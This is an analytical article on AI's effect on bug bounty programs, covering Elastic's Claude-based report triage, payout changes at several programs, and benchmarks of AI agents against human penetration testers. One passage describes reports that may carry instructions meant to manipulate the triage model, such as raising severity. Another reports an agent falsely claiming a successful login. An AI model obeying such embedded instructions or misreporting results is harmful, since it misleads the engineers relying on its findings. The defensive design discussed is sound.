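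Anthropic's model Claude analyzes each report in eight stages. It summarizes the claim, assesses whether the problem is real, identifies who could realistically exploit it, checks that Elastic still supports the product, scores the severity, assesses whether an automated test is feasible, recommends what to do, and checks its own analysis for bias. Kakavas considers identifying who could exploit the flaw the most important stage. A flaw adds little risk if exploiting it requires administrator rights and an administrator could already do the same damage.

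Claude also needs information that a general-purpose model would not have. For example, some Elastic features send requests to other servers by design. A report of such a request describes a vulnerability only if the request bypasses a security control or someone without the right permissions can trigger it. Elastic's engineers had to write down many such rules, which is similar to Sprague's point that someone has to supply the context for business logic flaws.

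A separate adversarial review then assesses the report independently before processing the first analysis. It scores the severity again and checks whether the analysis merely repeated the researcher's wording, which early versions did in over 30 percent of cases. In testing, the review caught errors such as inflated severity scores in roughly 15 percent of cases. If its findings fundamentally conflict with the analysis, the report goes straight to an engineer.

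When the analysis calls for a test, the system sets up Elastic's software on a new virtual machine, a simulated computer that it discards afterwards, and follows the researcher's steps. Those steps could be an attack, so the test environment has no internet access by default and the machine shuts down after 30 minutes. The system confirms about half of the findings it tests. Many of the others fail because the researcher used an old, unpatched version.

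A report might also contain instructions meant to manipulate Claude, such as an order to raise the severity, so Claude can't contact the researcher or approve a bounty. The system posts its findings as an internal comment, and an engineer makes the final decision on every report.

The analysis costs $0.50 to $1.15, and a test adds $0.80 to $4.90. Kakavas estimates that a typical report costs roughly $2. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour for an engineer, 30 to 60 minutes of manual triage costs $50 to $100. But an engineer still has to review the system's work, and Kakavas does not say how long that takes. If it takes ten minutes, the total cost is about $19 per report.

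### What 85 percent agreement leaves open

Elastic tested the system on 764 old reports with known outcomes. It agreed with the engineers on 85 percent of them and disagreed on about 115. Kakavas doesn't say how many of those were valid reports that the system rejected rather than invalid ones that it accepted. Accepting an invalid report wastes some of an engineer's time, while rejecting a valid one could leave a flaw open to attackers.

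Results from an earlier sample of 300 reports give some idea of the split. Over five rounds of adjustments, accuracy rose from 75 to 84 percent and precision from 52 to 68 percent. Precision is the share of reports the system accepted that engineers had also accepted. The table assumes the system accepted 30 percent of the sample, because it now rejects roughly 70 percent of reports at the analysis stage.

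| | Engineers accepted | Engineers rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System accepted | 61 | 29 | 90 |
| System rejected | 19 | 191 | 210 |
| Total | 80 | 220 | 300 |

On these numbers, the system would have rejected 19 of 80 valid reports, or nearly a quarter. That result depends heavily on the share of reports the system is assumed to have accepted. If it had accepted 40 percent of the sample, it would have missed about one valid report in ten, and if it had accepted 20 percent, about four in ten. A high agreement rate can also be misleading when most reports are invalid. Someone who rejected all 300 without reading them would have agreed with the engineers 73 percent of the time.

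Elastic improved the system after that test, partly because running it on the full history had exposed new weaknesses. The system was too strict with reports of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run malicious code in another user's browser, and it accepted too many reports of other injection flaws. Access control, the rules on who may do what, remained the hardest category.

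The 85 percent figure may still be too high. Elastic tuned its rules on more than 3,300 past reports, and Kakavas doesn't say whether the 764 were among them. A system usually does better on cases already used to correct it. Some of the engineers' original decisions may also have been wrong, so a system that agrees with them isn't necessarily right.

Kakavas writes that the remaining 15 percent go straight to people, but nobody knows in advance which verdicts an engineer would dispute. The adversarial review can flag a report when it disagrees with the first analysis, but not when both make the same mistake. The engineer then reads two analyses that support the wrong answer and may be less likely to question them. Kakavas called performance on new reports "the number that matters." By August, Elastic had used the system on live reports for several weeks and was collecting data on its accuracy.

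### Room for newcomers

A filter that depends on track record can shut out capable newcomers. Sprague acknowledges this risk. In the TechRadar article, she argued that a record of valid findings becomes more valuable as submissions rise, but also that researchers should expect "a door that stays open to newcomers" and real recourse when someone dismisses a valid report.

HackerOne's rules partly meet that standard. A newcomer can report to an unpaid disclosure program without an identity check, and one confirmed report there restores all three trial reports. Bugcrowd also recommends disclosure programs for building experience. But newcomers may have to work unpaid before they can compete freely for bounties, which is easier for people with another income.

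The filters can also make each other's mistakes worse. If an agent wrongly closes an established researcher's valid report, the researcher can keep submitting and can ask for mediation. A newcomer in the same position loses one of three attempts and may have no access to mediation. They can still get a person to look at the report by commenting on it, but only if they know this and are confident enough to argue. Mistaken automatic closures therefore probably harm newcomers more, which is another reason to publish how often they happen.

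Removing the filters would not necessarily help newcomers, because their reports would wait behind a larger number of useless ones. A Signal threshold seems defensible as long as people without a record can still send a few reports and get a quick answer. Node.js no longer gives them that chance on HackerOne, although they can still use Slack. HackerOne could show how well its rules work by publishing how many people submitted their first valid report each month, before and after the rules were introduced.

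## What happens to the price of a routine bug

Besides filtering who can send a report, a program can change what it pays. In the Help Net Security interview, Sprague predicted that researchers would earn less from routine medium-severity bugs, through smaller bounties or more competition for each bug, but not from findings that take deeper investigation.

### What a researcher can expect to earn

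A researcher who is deciding whether to look for a bug can estimate the average return like this:

Expected pay = bounty × chance the report is valid × chance of being first − cost of the work

The cost includes the researcher's time and any fees for AI tools, and the researcher bears it even if the report earns nothing. The example below uses invented numbers and assumes that everyone who finds the bug is equally likely to report it first.

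| | Before AI tools | With AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised bounty | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Chance the report is valid | 80% | 80% |
| Researchers who find the bug | 2 | 10 |
| Chance of being first | 50% | 10% |
| Average payment | $400 | $80 |
| Cost of the work | $240 | $60 |
| Expected pay | $160 | $20 |

The bounty is still $1,000 and the work costs a quarter as much, but expected pay falls from $160 to $20. The researcher could use the time saved to look for four bugs instead of one, but would expect to earn $80 in total, half as much as before. Earnings fall because competition grew fivefold while costs fell only fourfold. If costs had fallen faster than competition grew, the researcher would have come out ahead.

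Cheaper work also attracts more people. In this example, the search is worthwhile with up to 13 researchers finding the bug. With a fourteenth, the average payment drops to $57, less than the $60 the work costs. If the program halved the bounty to $500, the search would stop being worthwhile with the seventh researcher. The program would probably still get a report of the bug, with about half as many duplicates to sort through.

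Suppose instead that a researcher spends $1,500 worth of time looking for a deeper flaw that pays $10,000, with a 30 percent chance of producing a valid report and a 90 percent chance of being first. The expected payout is $2,700, or $1,200 after subtracting the value of the time, but 73 percent of such attempts earn nothing, so this work suits people who can go weeks without income. The chance of being first also falls as more people, or their models, become able to find the same flaw.

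Google has seen a fifteenfold rise in duplicate reports since 2023, which suggests that being the first to report a bug has become harder. We can't calculate the odds, because Google gave no matching figure for total reports.

### What a program has reason to pay

A company has little reason to pay an outsider more for a bug than it would cost to find the same bug in-house, or more than the cost of the harm that fixing it would prevent.

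Suppose a flaw has a 2 percent chance of causing a $100,000 loss, so fixing it is worth $2,000 on average. If the company's engineers would need $3,000 worth of time to find it, it makes sense to pay an outsider up to $2,000. If an AI scan can find it for $300, that limit drops to $300, even though the flaw is just as dangerous.

In-house searches have become easier to automate. A company can give an AI agent its code and a description of the likely threats, then have it check every change, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). Google built a small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, for frequent scans of this kind. In Google's tests, it found 55 confirmed issues in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, compared with 36 for Claude Opus 4.6, which several platforms linked to February's surge.

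Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has written this reasoning into its rules. Its *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) encourages original research over findings that duplicate those from open-source tools or the company's internal processes.

Besides the bounty for a valid report, a program also has to pay people to check the invalid ones. If a manual check costs $50 to $100, as it would at Elastic's pace, a program where 25 percent of reports are valid spends $200 to $400 on triage for every valid report. At 17 percent, that rises to roughly $300 to $600. At 5 percent, about curl's rate before it stopped paying bounties, it reaches $1,000 to $2,000. These figures are probably too high for programs that get many duplicates, which are quicker to dismiss, but they show why a program might cut its bounties even for bugs it can't find itself.

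Neither limit determines what a program will pay. A company may pay more than a routine bug is worth to keep good researchers interested in its systems, hoping they will find something serious later.

### The Internet Bug Bounty cut every price

Sprague forecast lower pay for the kind of flaw that a scanner can find in a minute. Published prices are an imperfect test of that forecast because most of them depend on severity. Such a flaw and a refund flaw that took a week to understand may both be medium-severity, and would then earn the same listed bounty.

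The Internet Bug Bounty, a HackerOne program that pays for flaws found in open-source software, made some of the steepest cuts. Software companies fund it, and it has awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. About 80 percent of its payouts have been for finding flaws and 20 percent for helping to fix them.

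The Internet Bug Bounty program stopped accepting new submissions on 27 March 2026. HackerOne said AI-assisted research was finding more flaws faster, and that the balance between paying for discovery and paying for repair needed to change. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) pointed out that this explanation left it unclear whether the problem was spam or more good reports than anyone could pay for and fix.

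HackerOne kept paying for reports already in the queue, but at much lower rates. The Register reported the new rates in May, and *Работайте бесплатно* (2026), an article on the Russian technology news site CNews, retells its account.

| Severity | Old reward | New reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $597 | $68 | −89% |
| Medium | $1,843 | $297 | −84% |
| High | $4,429 | $1,009 | −77% |
| Critical | $9,250 | $2,257 | −76% |

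Rewards for low- and medium-severity flaws fell by the largest percentage, as Sprague's argument would predict. A medium-severity flaw used to earn a fifth as much as a critical one and now earns about an eighth. But rewards for critical flaws fell too, by three quarters, although Sprague told Zorz that programs were paying more for critical and novel findings.

The program's funding may explain the difference. HackerOne told The Register that rewards adjust automatically to the contributions of active sponsors, but did not answer when asked whether AI-generated reports had affected payouts. The average reward would fall by three quarters if the number of valid reports quadrupled while contributions stayed the same, or if sponsors withdrew three quarters of the money while the number of valid reports stayed the same. Without figures for contributions and valid reports, we can't tell how much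 of the cut was due to AI.

The program cut rewards for minor flaws by a larger percentage than other rewards, which suggests that it gave those flaws lower priority. A shortage of money alone would probably have reduced every reward by the same percentage. However, the formula for dividing the money could have caused the larger cuts without anyone intending it.

### GitHub pays for a track record

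GitHub's new bug bounty rates took effect on 27 July 2026. Its public program now pays a fixed amount for each severity level instead of a range, and its invitation-only VIP program pays several times as much. The old ranges in this table come from The Hacker News.

| Severity | Old public range | New public reward | VIP reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $617–$2,000 | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $4,000–$10,000 | $2,000 | $7,500 |
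| High | $10,000–$20,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $20,000–$30,000 or more | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

The public rewards for medium, high and critical flaws all fell to exactly half the bottom of their old ranges. Compared with the middle of those ranges, medium fell by 71 percent, high by 67 percent and critical by about 60 percent. By that measure, rewards for less serious flaws were cut more, as at the Internet Bug Bounty, but the differences are fairly small.

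The gap between the two programs is much larger. A VIP researcher earns $7,500 for a medium-severity flaw, more than the $5,000 the public program pays for a high-severity one. For equally serious flaws, a VIP researcher can earn three or four times as much as someone in the public program. GitHub now bases pay on the researcher's record as well as on severity, which Sprague's forecast about types of bugs doesn't cover.

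To qualify for the VIP program, a researcher needs one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. Four medium findings earn $8,000 at public rates, compared with $30,000 in the VIP program. Seven low findings earn only $1,750 at public rates. A routine bug may be worth more to an ambitious newcomer than its listed price, because it counts towards better pay later. A researcher who qualified and then found ten medium flaws would earn $55,000 more for them than in the public program.

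But qualifying may not guarantee an invitation. The Hacker News noted that GitHub's announcement left this unclear and gave no period within which researchers must make the findings. GitHub's earlier rules required at least $20,000 in earnings and two reports in the previous two years, and even meeting them didn't guarantee a place.

GitHub said it made the change because its queue of reports was growing and it wanted to "reduce the noise." It did not say that medium-severity flaws had become easy to find. Its cuts therefore fit the explanation that triage is costly at least as well as they fit Sprague's argument about scarcity. A company that trusts a researcher's reports can spend less on checking them and more on the bounty.

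### Google cut its Chrome rewards, then raised them

Google changed its Chrome rewards twice in 2026. On 30 April it set a base reward of $500 for memory safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Reports of more serious flaws could earn a multiple of that amount. Security researchers cited in SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* said some rewards had fallen to a tenth of their previous amount.

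Google said its own tools could now help explain bugs and suggest fixes, so it no longer needed long write-ups, only short reports with proof that the bug existed. Paganini (2026) noted in *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* that the company still expected to pay more in total in 2026.

At the same time, Google dropped special bonuses for showing that an attacker could run code in Chrome's renderer, the part that processes web pages. Google said AI had made demonstrating these techniques "almost routine," in the Spanish newspaper OKDiario's translation (*Hasta 20.000 dólares por un solo error*). These were serious attacks that had earned a bonus only a year earlier. Difficult work can therefore become routine quickly, and a researcher who learns a difficult technique can't assume that it will keep paying as much.

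On 13 October, Google raised the base reward for memory flaws to $2,000. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that Google pays more than it did before AI tools improved. If a reward fell to a tenth of its old level in April and then quadrupled, it would still be 60 percent below where it started.

Google also introduced a flat $2,000 for medium-severity flaws of other kinds, according to Help Net Security's *Google quadruples Chrome bug bounty base pay* (2026). To earn it, the report must include a fix or lead directly to one. This is evidence against a general fall in medium-severity prices, but the researcher now has to do more than point out the bug. AI can reduce the work of finding a flaw without reducing the work of fixing it by as much.

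In the October announcement, Google also said that a primary goal of the Chrome program is to learn which flaws are most severe and hardest to find, so that it can improve its own testing. A report does little for that goal if Google's tools would have caught the bug the next day.

### The highest rewards

Google raised its top reward for Android devices in the spring. It now pays up to $1.5 million, up from $1 million, for an attack on the Pixel phone's security chip that requires no action by the user and survives a restart. The reward for a version that doesn't survive a restart rose from $500,000 to $750,000. Google said it was focusing on flaws that do the most harm to users and are harder for AI tools to find, much as Sprague predicted.

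AI has already helped researchers earn one of Chrome's highest bug bounties. Cubbins (2026), in *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit*, reported that XBOW, which builds AI hacking tools, earned the bounty after its researchers used an OpenAI model to build a full-chain exploit in six days. A full chain combines several flaws to get from a web page to control of the system outside the browser's protections.

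In April, Google limited full-chain bonuses to four, and OKDiario found that it had awarded them all by 16 October. Google has not said when it will offer more. The advertised price of this work did not fall, but a fifth researcher with an equally good exploit would have missed the bonus. The chance of being first in the formula therefore became the chance of being among the first four.

OpenAI's new prices are the clearest evidence against Sprague's forecast. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the midpoints of the company's reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base bounty of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000.

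Rewards for medium-severity flaws may have risen less than the average, and the $100,000 maximum isn't new. The higher total of $172,000 comes from bonuses, including one for well-documented reports and one for researchers with a good record at OpenAI. But OpenAI also uses its own models to find and reproduce flaws in its software, so companies that can find bugs cheaply in-house don't always pay outsiders less. OpenAI may expect a successful attack to be unusually costly, or its old rewards may have been too low to attract the people it wanted.

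### Programs that stopped paying

Other companies have stopped paying for bugs altogether, even critical ones. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, did so in April 2026, according to Techzine's *Nextcloud ends bug bounty program due to too many low-quality reports*. The company said generic AI-generated reports had made it hard to pick out the good ones. It still accepts reports through HackerOne.

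Google paused its open-source bug bounty program on 1 October and no longer lists a reward for product vulnerabilities in any of its four tiers of projects, even the most important, Help Net Security reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). Researchers can still submit findings to other Google programs, including one that pays for security improvements to open-source code. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

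Intel's case is less clear. Phoronix's *Intel Appears To End Its Bug Bounty Program* reported that Intel had suspended a program that paid $500 to $100,000 per flaw and opened a new one "without bounties." Intel gave no reason. Phoronix suspected a flood of AI reports, but Tom's Hardware's *Intel suspends bug bounty program that paid up to $100,000 per flaw* cautioned that AI may have had less effect on hardware and firmware than on other software. The suspension was apparently a change of course, since Intel had been considering better bounties and bonuses in January.

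The work of handling bad reports explains these decisions better than a gradual fall in the price of routine bugs, at least for Nextcloud and Google. The companies also stopped paying for critical flaws, which a fall in the price of routine bugs can't explain. A high reward for critical flaws encourages people to submit speculative reports and exaggerate their severity, so cutting only the low and medium rewards might not have reduced the number of bad reports much.

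The savings from ending a bounty depend on how many good researchers keep reporting without pay. curl received more good reports after it ended its bounty, but anyone can download and scan its code, while finding flaws in Intel's hardware can take specialist equipment and knowledge. In 2020, 105 of the 231 vulnerabilities Intel addressed came through its bounty program. If many of the researchers behind such reports now spend their time elsewhere, Intel could lose more than it saves.

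### When the price changes after the work is done

Researchers usually do the work before knowing exactly how much they will earn, so the bounty in the formula is uncertain too, especially when a program takes months to pay.

One researcher told The Register that the Internet Bug Bounty had paid him $297 for a medium-severity flaw that would previously have earned $1,843. Another, Jakub Ciolek, reported two flaws in Argo CD, a tool for managing software on groups of servers, in autumn 2025 and expected about $8,500. The developers fixed both flaws, but according to CNews he had still received nothing when The Register asked HackerOne about the delay. HackerOne then wrote to him that a temporary backlog was holding up his reward.

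Other programs protected researchers from this risk. GitHub kept its old prices for reports submitted before 27 July, and Nextcloud did the same for those submitted before 22 April. When prices rose, Google applied the new Chrome rules to reports still awaiting a decision that had arrived after 30 April, and OpenAI topped up bounties it had awarded in the previous 30 days.

These rules matter more as queues grow. If a researcher thinks there is a one-in-four chance that a $2,000 reward will fall to $500 before the program pays, the reward is worth $1,625 on average. A program that guarantees the price in effect at submission can offer a somewhat lower bounty and be just as attractive.

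### Why an unfixed medium-severity bug may cost more

A bug can become more dangerous and still become cheaper to buy, so Sprague's point that cheaper discovery also helps attackers is consistent with her forecast of lower prices.

In the earlier example, the flaw had a 2 percent chance of causing a $100,000 loss. If attackers with AI tools raise that chance to 10 percent, fixing the flaw becomes worth $10,000 instead of $2,000. This gives a company that can find the flaw with a $300 scan a much stronger reason to run the scan, but still no reason to pay an outsider more than $300.

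If a company lacks the staff or tools to run such scans and would still need $3,000 worth of engineers' time to find the flaw itself, the most it should pay an outsider rises from $2,000 to $3,000. Prices for the same kind of bug could therefore fall at companies with good in-house tools and rise at companies without them. Either kind of company avoids the loss only if it fixes the flaw before an attacker uses it.

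## Finding flaws: where people still have an advantage over AI

Whether deeper findings hold their value depends on how long they stay hard for AI to find. Sprague told Help Net Security that business logic work is the hardest to automate, followed by chaining. Tests from 2026 give some support to her view of business logic. Her case for chaining is weaker, because models have already helped researchers build attacks that used to take weeks.

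### Why a refund can be harder to judge than a line of code

If an online shop publishes reviews exactly as customers type them, someone can submit code instead of a review, and other visitors' browsers may run it. This flaw is called cross-site scripting. A tester can recognize it without knowing anything else about the shop, because no shop wants strangers' code to run in its customers' browsers.

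*ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) explains that in every flaw of this kind, outside input reaches a dangerous operation before the program makes that input safe. A developer can therefore write one rule for a programming language, and software can use it to check every application in that language.

Suppose the shop gives customers $10 in store credit for every $100 they spend. A customer buys a $100 coat, receives the credit and later returns the coat.

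| | Customer's money | Store credit |
|---|---|---|
| Before the order | $100 | $0 |
| After buying the coat | $0 | $10 |
| After returning the coat | $100 | $10 |

The customer has all the money back and still has a $10 credit. Every step ran as its developers wrote it. The order system issued the credit for the purchase, and the refund system returned the price of the coat, but nobody had programmed the refund system to cancel the credit.

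Whether this is a flaw depends on why the shop gave the credit. If the $10 was an apology for late delivery, the customer should probably keep it, even though the balances would look the same. Duarte and colleagues give a similar example, in which any logged-in user can open any invoice. That is a flaw if each invoice belongs to one account, but not if the company meant to share them.

To recognize the refund flaw, a tester has to know that the credit was a reward for buying and that a refund should cancel it. They should also find out whether an employee or an overnight program takes the credit back later, in which case the shop may lose nothing. Some of this may be in the shop's terms and conditions, and some may be known only to its staff.

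The test result doesn't settle the question either. When cross-site scripting works, the tester can see the code run, but the shop shows the same "refund complete" message whether or not the customer should have kept the credit.

### Giving a model the rules

The shop could give a model its refund policy, a test account and a rule such as "after a full refund, a customer should have no more money and credit than before the order." The model could then buy and return items in different ways and compare the balances. In the example, the customer has $100 before the order and $110 after the refund, so the model would report a problem. This test doesn't require an understanding of why shops give rewards.

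This is roughly the division of labor Sprague described, but writing the rules is still difficult. The rule above would also flag every customer who kept an apology credit, so someone has to think of that exception. A large shop has many such rules and may still be missing one that nobody thought to write down.

A model can also try to infer the rules from the source code. Duarte and colleagues built ABSENTIA to do this for broken access control, a flaw that lets people see or change things they shouldn't. Access control overlaps with business logic because each application has its own rules.

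ABSENTIA first maps the application's routes (the addresses at which it accepts requests) and links each one to the code and permission checks behind it. A model also works out how the application decides who may see which records, for example by ownership or by role. ABSENTIA then infers what each route should guarantee and tries to construct a request that would break that guarantee. Finally, it looks for violations that involve several routes.

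Duarte and colleagues tested this on 30 published access control flaws in 25 open-source applications. ABSENTIA found 19. An agent that used the same model without the procedure found three, and the code scanners CodeQL and Semgrep found none. The applications had a median of 220 routes, so an agent that reads only some of them can easily miss the faulty one. Duarte and colleagues attribute ABSENTIA's better result to checking every route.

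These results weaken Sprague's argument that the rules may not be clear from the code, since a model could work out enough of them to find 19 flaws. But access rules are probably easier to work out from code than refund rules. If an invoice record names an owner, a model can guess that only the owner should read it, but a record of a $10 credit may not show whether it was a reward or an apology.

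ABSENTIA also needs the source code, which outside researchers usually don't have for a company's own website. The company can run such a tool on its own code before it offers a bounty. It would have to check about two findings for each real one, since a second model confirmed only 51 percent of them. Access control flaws may therefore become easy for companies to find themselves before refund flaws do.

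### Agents on 132 business logic flaws

In *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026), Yang, Xu and colleagues tested agents on a wider range of business logic. They collected 132 flaws that open-source projects disclosed between January 2025 and March 2026, and rebuilt the vulnerable software in isolated environments. They also removed product names and other identifying details so that a model would have to find each flaw rather than remember it.

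Each agent attempted each flaw twice, once with only the running application and once with the source code as well. Each attempt was limited to 20 minutes and $5. A hidden check counted an attempt as successful only if the agent caused the specific violation, such as creating an administrator's access token from an ordinary account.

| Model | Without source code | With source code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
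| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.7% | 26.5% | 23.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.9% | 21.2% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 25.0% | 18.2% |
| GLM 5.2 | 13.6% | 21.2% | 17.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.5% | 6.8% | 5.7% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1.5% | 7.6% | 4.5% |

All six agents together found 63 of the 132 flaws.

Yang and colleagues then examined all 1,353 failed attempts. The most common problem, in 35 percent of them, was that the agent did not work out who should be barred from doing what, and under which conditions. For Opus 4.8, the figure was 59 percent. One application allowed people with read-only access to see a software project but not its unpublished releases. Opus 4.8 recognized this rule without the source code. GPT-5.4 found four real defects in the same application but never noticed that the release was unpublished.

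This supports Sprague's explanation of why business logic is difficult. But in 24 percent of the failed attempts, the agent got stuck in a loop, lost track of an account it needed or otherwise failed to carry out a proper test. Better agents could probably avoid many of these mistakes without learning more about how a business handles refunds or approvals.

More time helped only a little. Yang and colleagues chose ten flaws that no agent had found, added newer models, and allowed 60 minutes and $50 per attempt. Eight of 160 attempts succeeded, finding three of the ten flaws, and five of those eight finished within the original limits. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with four successes in 20 attempts. OpenAI's safeguards blocked all 20 attempts by the more recent GPT-6 Astra, so the results don't show what that model could do.

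Removing the product names also made the test harder than many real searches, because bug bounty researchers normally know which product they are testing. When Yang and colleagues restored the names for 20 of the flaws, the success rate on those flaws rose from 21 to 41 percent. The lower figure therefore probably understates what agents can do with well-known open-source software. It may be a better guide to how they perform on a company's own code, which is less likely to be in a model's training data.

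The test doesn't show that people do better, because no people took part. A professional with 20 minutes and an unfamiliar application might also miss most of these flaws. To measure the advantage Sprague described, someone would have to give people and current agents the same applications and the same amount of time, then count business logic flaws separately.

Attackers may already have used AI to find a flaw of this kind. longform.social reports that Google's threat intelligence group linked an AI model to an attack on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity after the password. Google's researchers said models could find "dormant logic errors" that look correct to ordinary scanners. Their evidence for the link included an invented severity score and unusually thorough help text in the attack program. Those signs suggest a model wrote the program but are weaker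 evidence that it found the flaw.

### What the researcher survey can show

Sprague's evidence, HackerOne's survey of researchers, was less direct. The 72 percent who named business logic flaws as their fastest-growing category may still find few of them. Someone who reported one such flaw last year and three this year has tripled their total, even if they also reported 50 other bugs. The growth may also be partly due to AI models becoming better at helping researchers find these flaws. Sprague told McKinsey in May that researchers were building AI tools to find deeper problems, including logic flaws.

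The 68 percent who said AI had pushed them toward more complex bugs may have been avoiding competition for routine ones. This would make sense even if AI could also find complex bugs, as long as fewer people were using it to look for them.

The kinds of flaws reported to HackerOne had already begun to change before this survey. Williams wrote that cross-site scripting had declined from its 2024 peak, while access control flaws were becoming more common. These trends are better evidence of what researchers find than their opinions are, but they don't compare researchers with AI models, so Sprague's caution about her evidence seems right.

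### Autonomous agents and the HackerOne rankings

In 2025, HackerOne's data was consistent with machines finding familiar flaws and people finding the rest. Knowles (2025), in *AI vulnerability reports surge as hackbots reshape cyber risks*, described the findings of autonomous agents as surface-level. Williams reported that 78 percent of the agents' roughly 560 valid reports were about cross-site scripting, which leaves about 120 on all other kinds of flaw combined.

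Companies that make such agents soon began to advertise their high positions in HackerOne's rankings. HACKBOX's *HackerOne Releases Q4 Rankings* (2026) announced that its product HACKBOX.AI had ranked first overall for the fourth quarter of 2025, shortly after joining. FireCompass (2026) reported that its agent had ranked second for critical findings on one US business leaderboard in July, ahead of XBOW, with a computing budget of about $5,000 a month.

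A ranking mostly measures how much successful work an account did in a given period. A resolved report earns the same reputation points no matter how long the flaw took to find. An agent that tests hundreds of websites day and night can collect many points from routine bugs, while a person who spends a month on one difficult flaw collects few. A ranking for critical findings reflects severity better, but it still doesn't measure how hard the flaws were to find.

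A product's rank also depends on which leaderboard is cited and when. HackerOne's boards reset every quarter and change daily, and users can filter them by country and type of target. FireCompass acknowledged that its positions were "point-in-time peaks." HACKBOX did not say how much its staff helped to choose targets or check reports, so its first place doesn't show that the product worked alone.

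### Professionals and agents on the same network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed comparison between people and agents, run on a live university network of about 8,000 computers and other devices. The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each and asked them to spend at least ten hours looking for flaws. They gave the same task to several AI agents, including their own, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns work to other models and a separate component checks the findings.

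Each valid finding earned points for its severity and for how technically difficult it was to detect and exploit. The table lists the top three professionals, both versions of ARTEMIS, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

| | Findings | Valid | Severity points | Difficulty points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
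| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| Third-best professional | 13 | 100% | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |

ARTEMIS came second overall, beating nine of the ten professionals. It would also have come second on severity points alone, which are closer to how bug bounties pay, but behind a different professional. The overall winner took the lead because of difficult findings.

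The better version of ARTEMIS cost $59 an hour to run, about as much as a professional penetration tester earns. The GPT-5 version cost $18 an hour, but nearly half its findings were wrong. In one case, ARTEMIS reported a successful login because the server returned "200 OK," but the site had sent it back to the login page.

Eight of the ten people found a serious flaw in a remote-control tool with a graphical interface. ARTEMIS missed it because it had trouble with graphical interfaces. But ARTEMIS broke into an older server that none of the people could exploit, because their browsers would not open its outdated page. When Lin and colleagues gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. Its main difficulty seems to have been noticing what to look for.

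The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. The sample was also small, and the models were from 2025, so the results may be weak evidence about the gap in late 2026.

HackerOne drew a broader conclusion in *Stanford’s Test Proves the Point*, where Aggarwal and Singh credited people with an advantage in "business logic and application-layer flaws." Two of their examples were cross-site scripting and SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query. Both are well-known code flaws that are defined the same way everywhere, and ARTEMIS found both when it had hints. The study therefore provides little evidence about business logic.

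Aggarwal and Singh's argument about chaining attacks was better supported. The strongest human testers tended to use one successful attack to get further into the network, whereas ARTEMIS often reported a flaw and moved on. The best professional also scored over 60 percent more difficulty points than the best agent.

The cloud security company Wiz and the AI security lab Irregular ran a smaller test with models from the second half of 2025. Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans* reports that agents solved nine of ten laboratory challenges, all of which an experienced tester had already solved. One challenge was a session logic flaw based on a real finding that had earned $20,000. The agents solved it for less than $10 per success, so those models could already exploit some logic flaws.

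The agents did worse when they had to choose their own targets. They solved fewer challenges, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. Wiz also had an agent investigate a real security incident. The agent kept to the short list of addresses it started with and made about 500 tool calls in an hour without finding the cause. A person who had watched it fail then searched much more widely and found an exposed administration page with a default password in about five minutes. This was one case, and the person had the advantage of seeing the agent's failed attempt, but it shows how an agent can waste an hour on a poor initial assumption.

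Aikido, a security company that sells automated testing, reached the opposite conclusion from HackerOne about whether people are better than AI at finding flaws in business logic. Its *Autonomous vs. Manual Pentesting Benchmark* compared AI with manual testers on four live web applications. According to the benchmark, the AI found critical logic flaws, including forged electronic signatures, that people had missed under time pressure. But Aikido has as much reason to favor AI as HackerOne has to favor a mixture of people and AI.

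Independent comparisons of AI agents with people are still rare. In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of research on AI security agents, only about 12 percent of the papers made one. BountyBench, for example, tests ten agents on finding, exploiting and repairing flaws from 40 bug bounties. Its dollar amounts show what the work is worth, but not how well a professional would do in the same time. Lin and colleagues reported that the leading models scored around 50 percent or less on BountyBench's detection task in late 2025.

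Benchmarks can also miss good work by agents. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested agents on realistic web applications with a list of flaws to find, and the agents sometimes reported real, previously unknown flaws that weren't on the list. Neither this benchmark nor Yang and colleagues counted such findings. A low score on a fixed list of flaws may therefore underestimate how many bugs an agent would find in a bounty program that accepts any valid report.

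### Chaining is easier to search

Each weakness in a chain has to give the attacker what the next one requires. If a researcher has found 30 minor weaknesses in an application, there are 870 ways to put two of them in order and 24,360 ways to put three in order. Most combinations are useless, but a model can consider far more of them than a person can.

A model can also often check whether a chain works. If the goal is to take control of a server, it can test whether it has control and keep trying until it does. The refund example has no such clear test unless someone supplies the rule about credits. This difference makes it plausible to rank business logic above chaining, as Sprague does.

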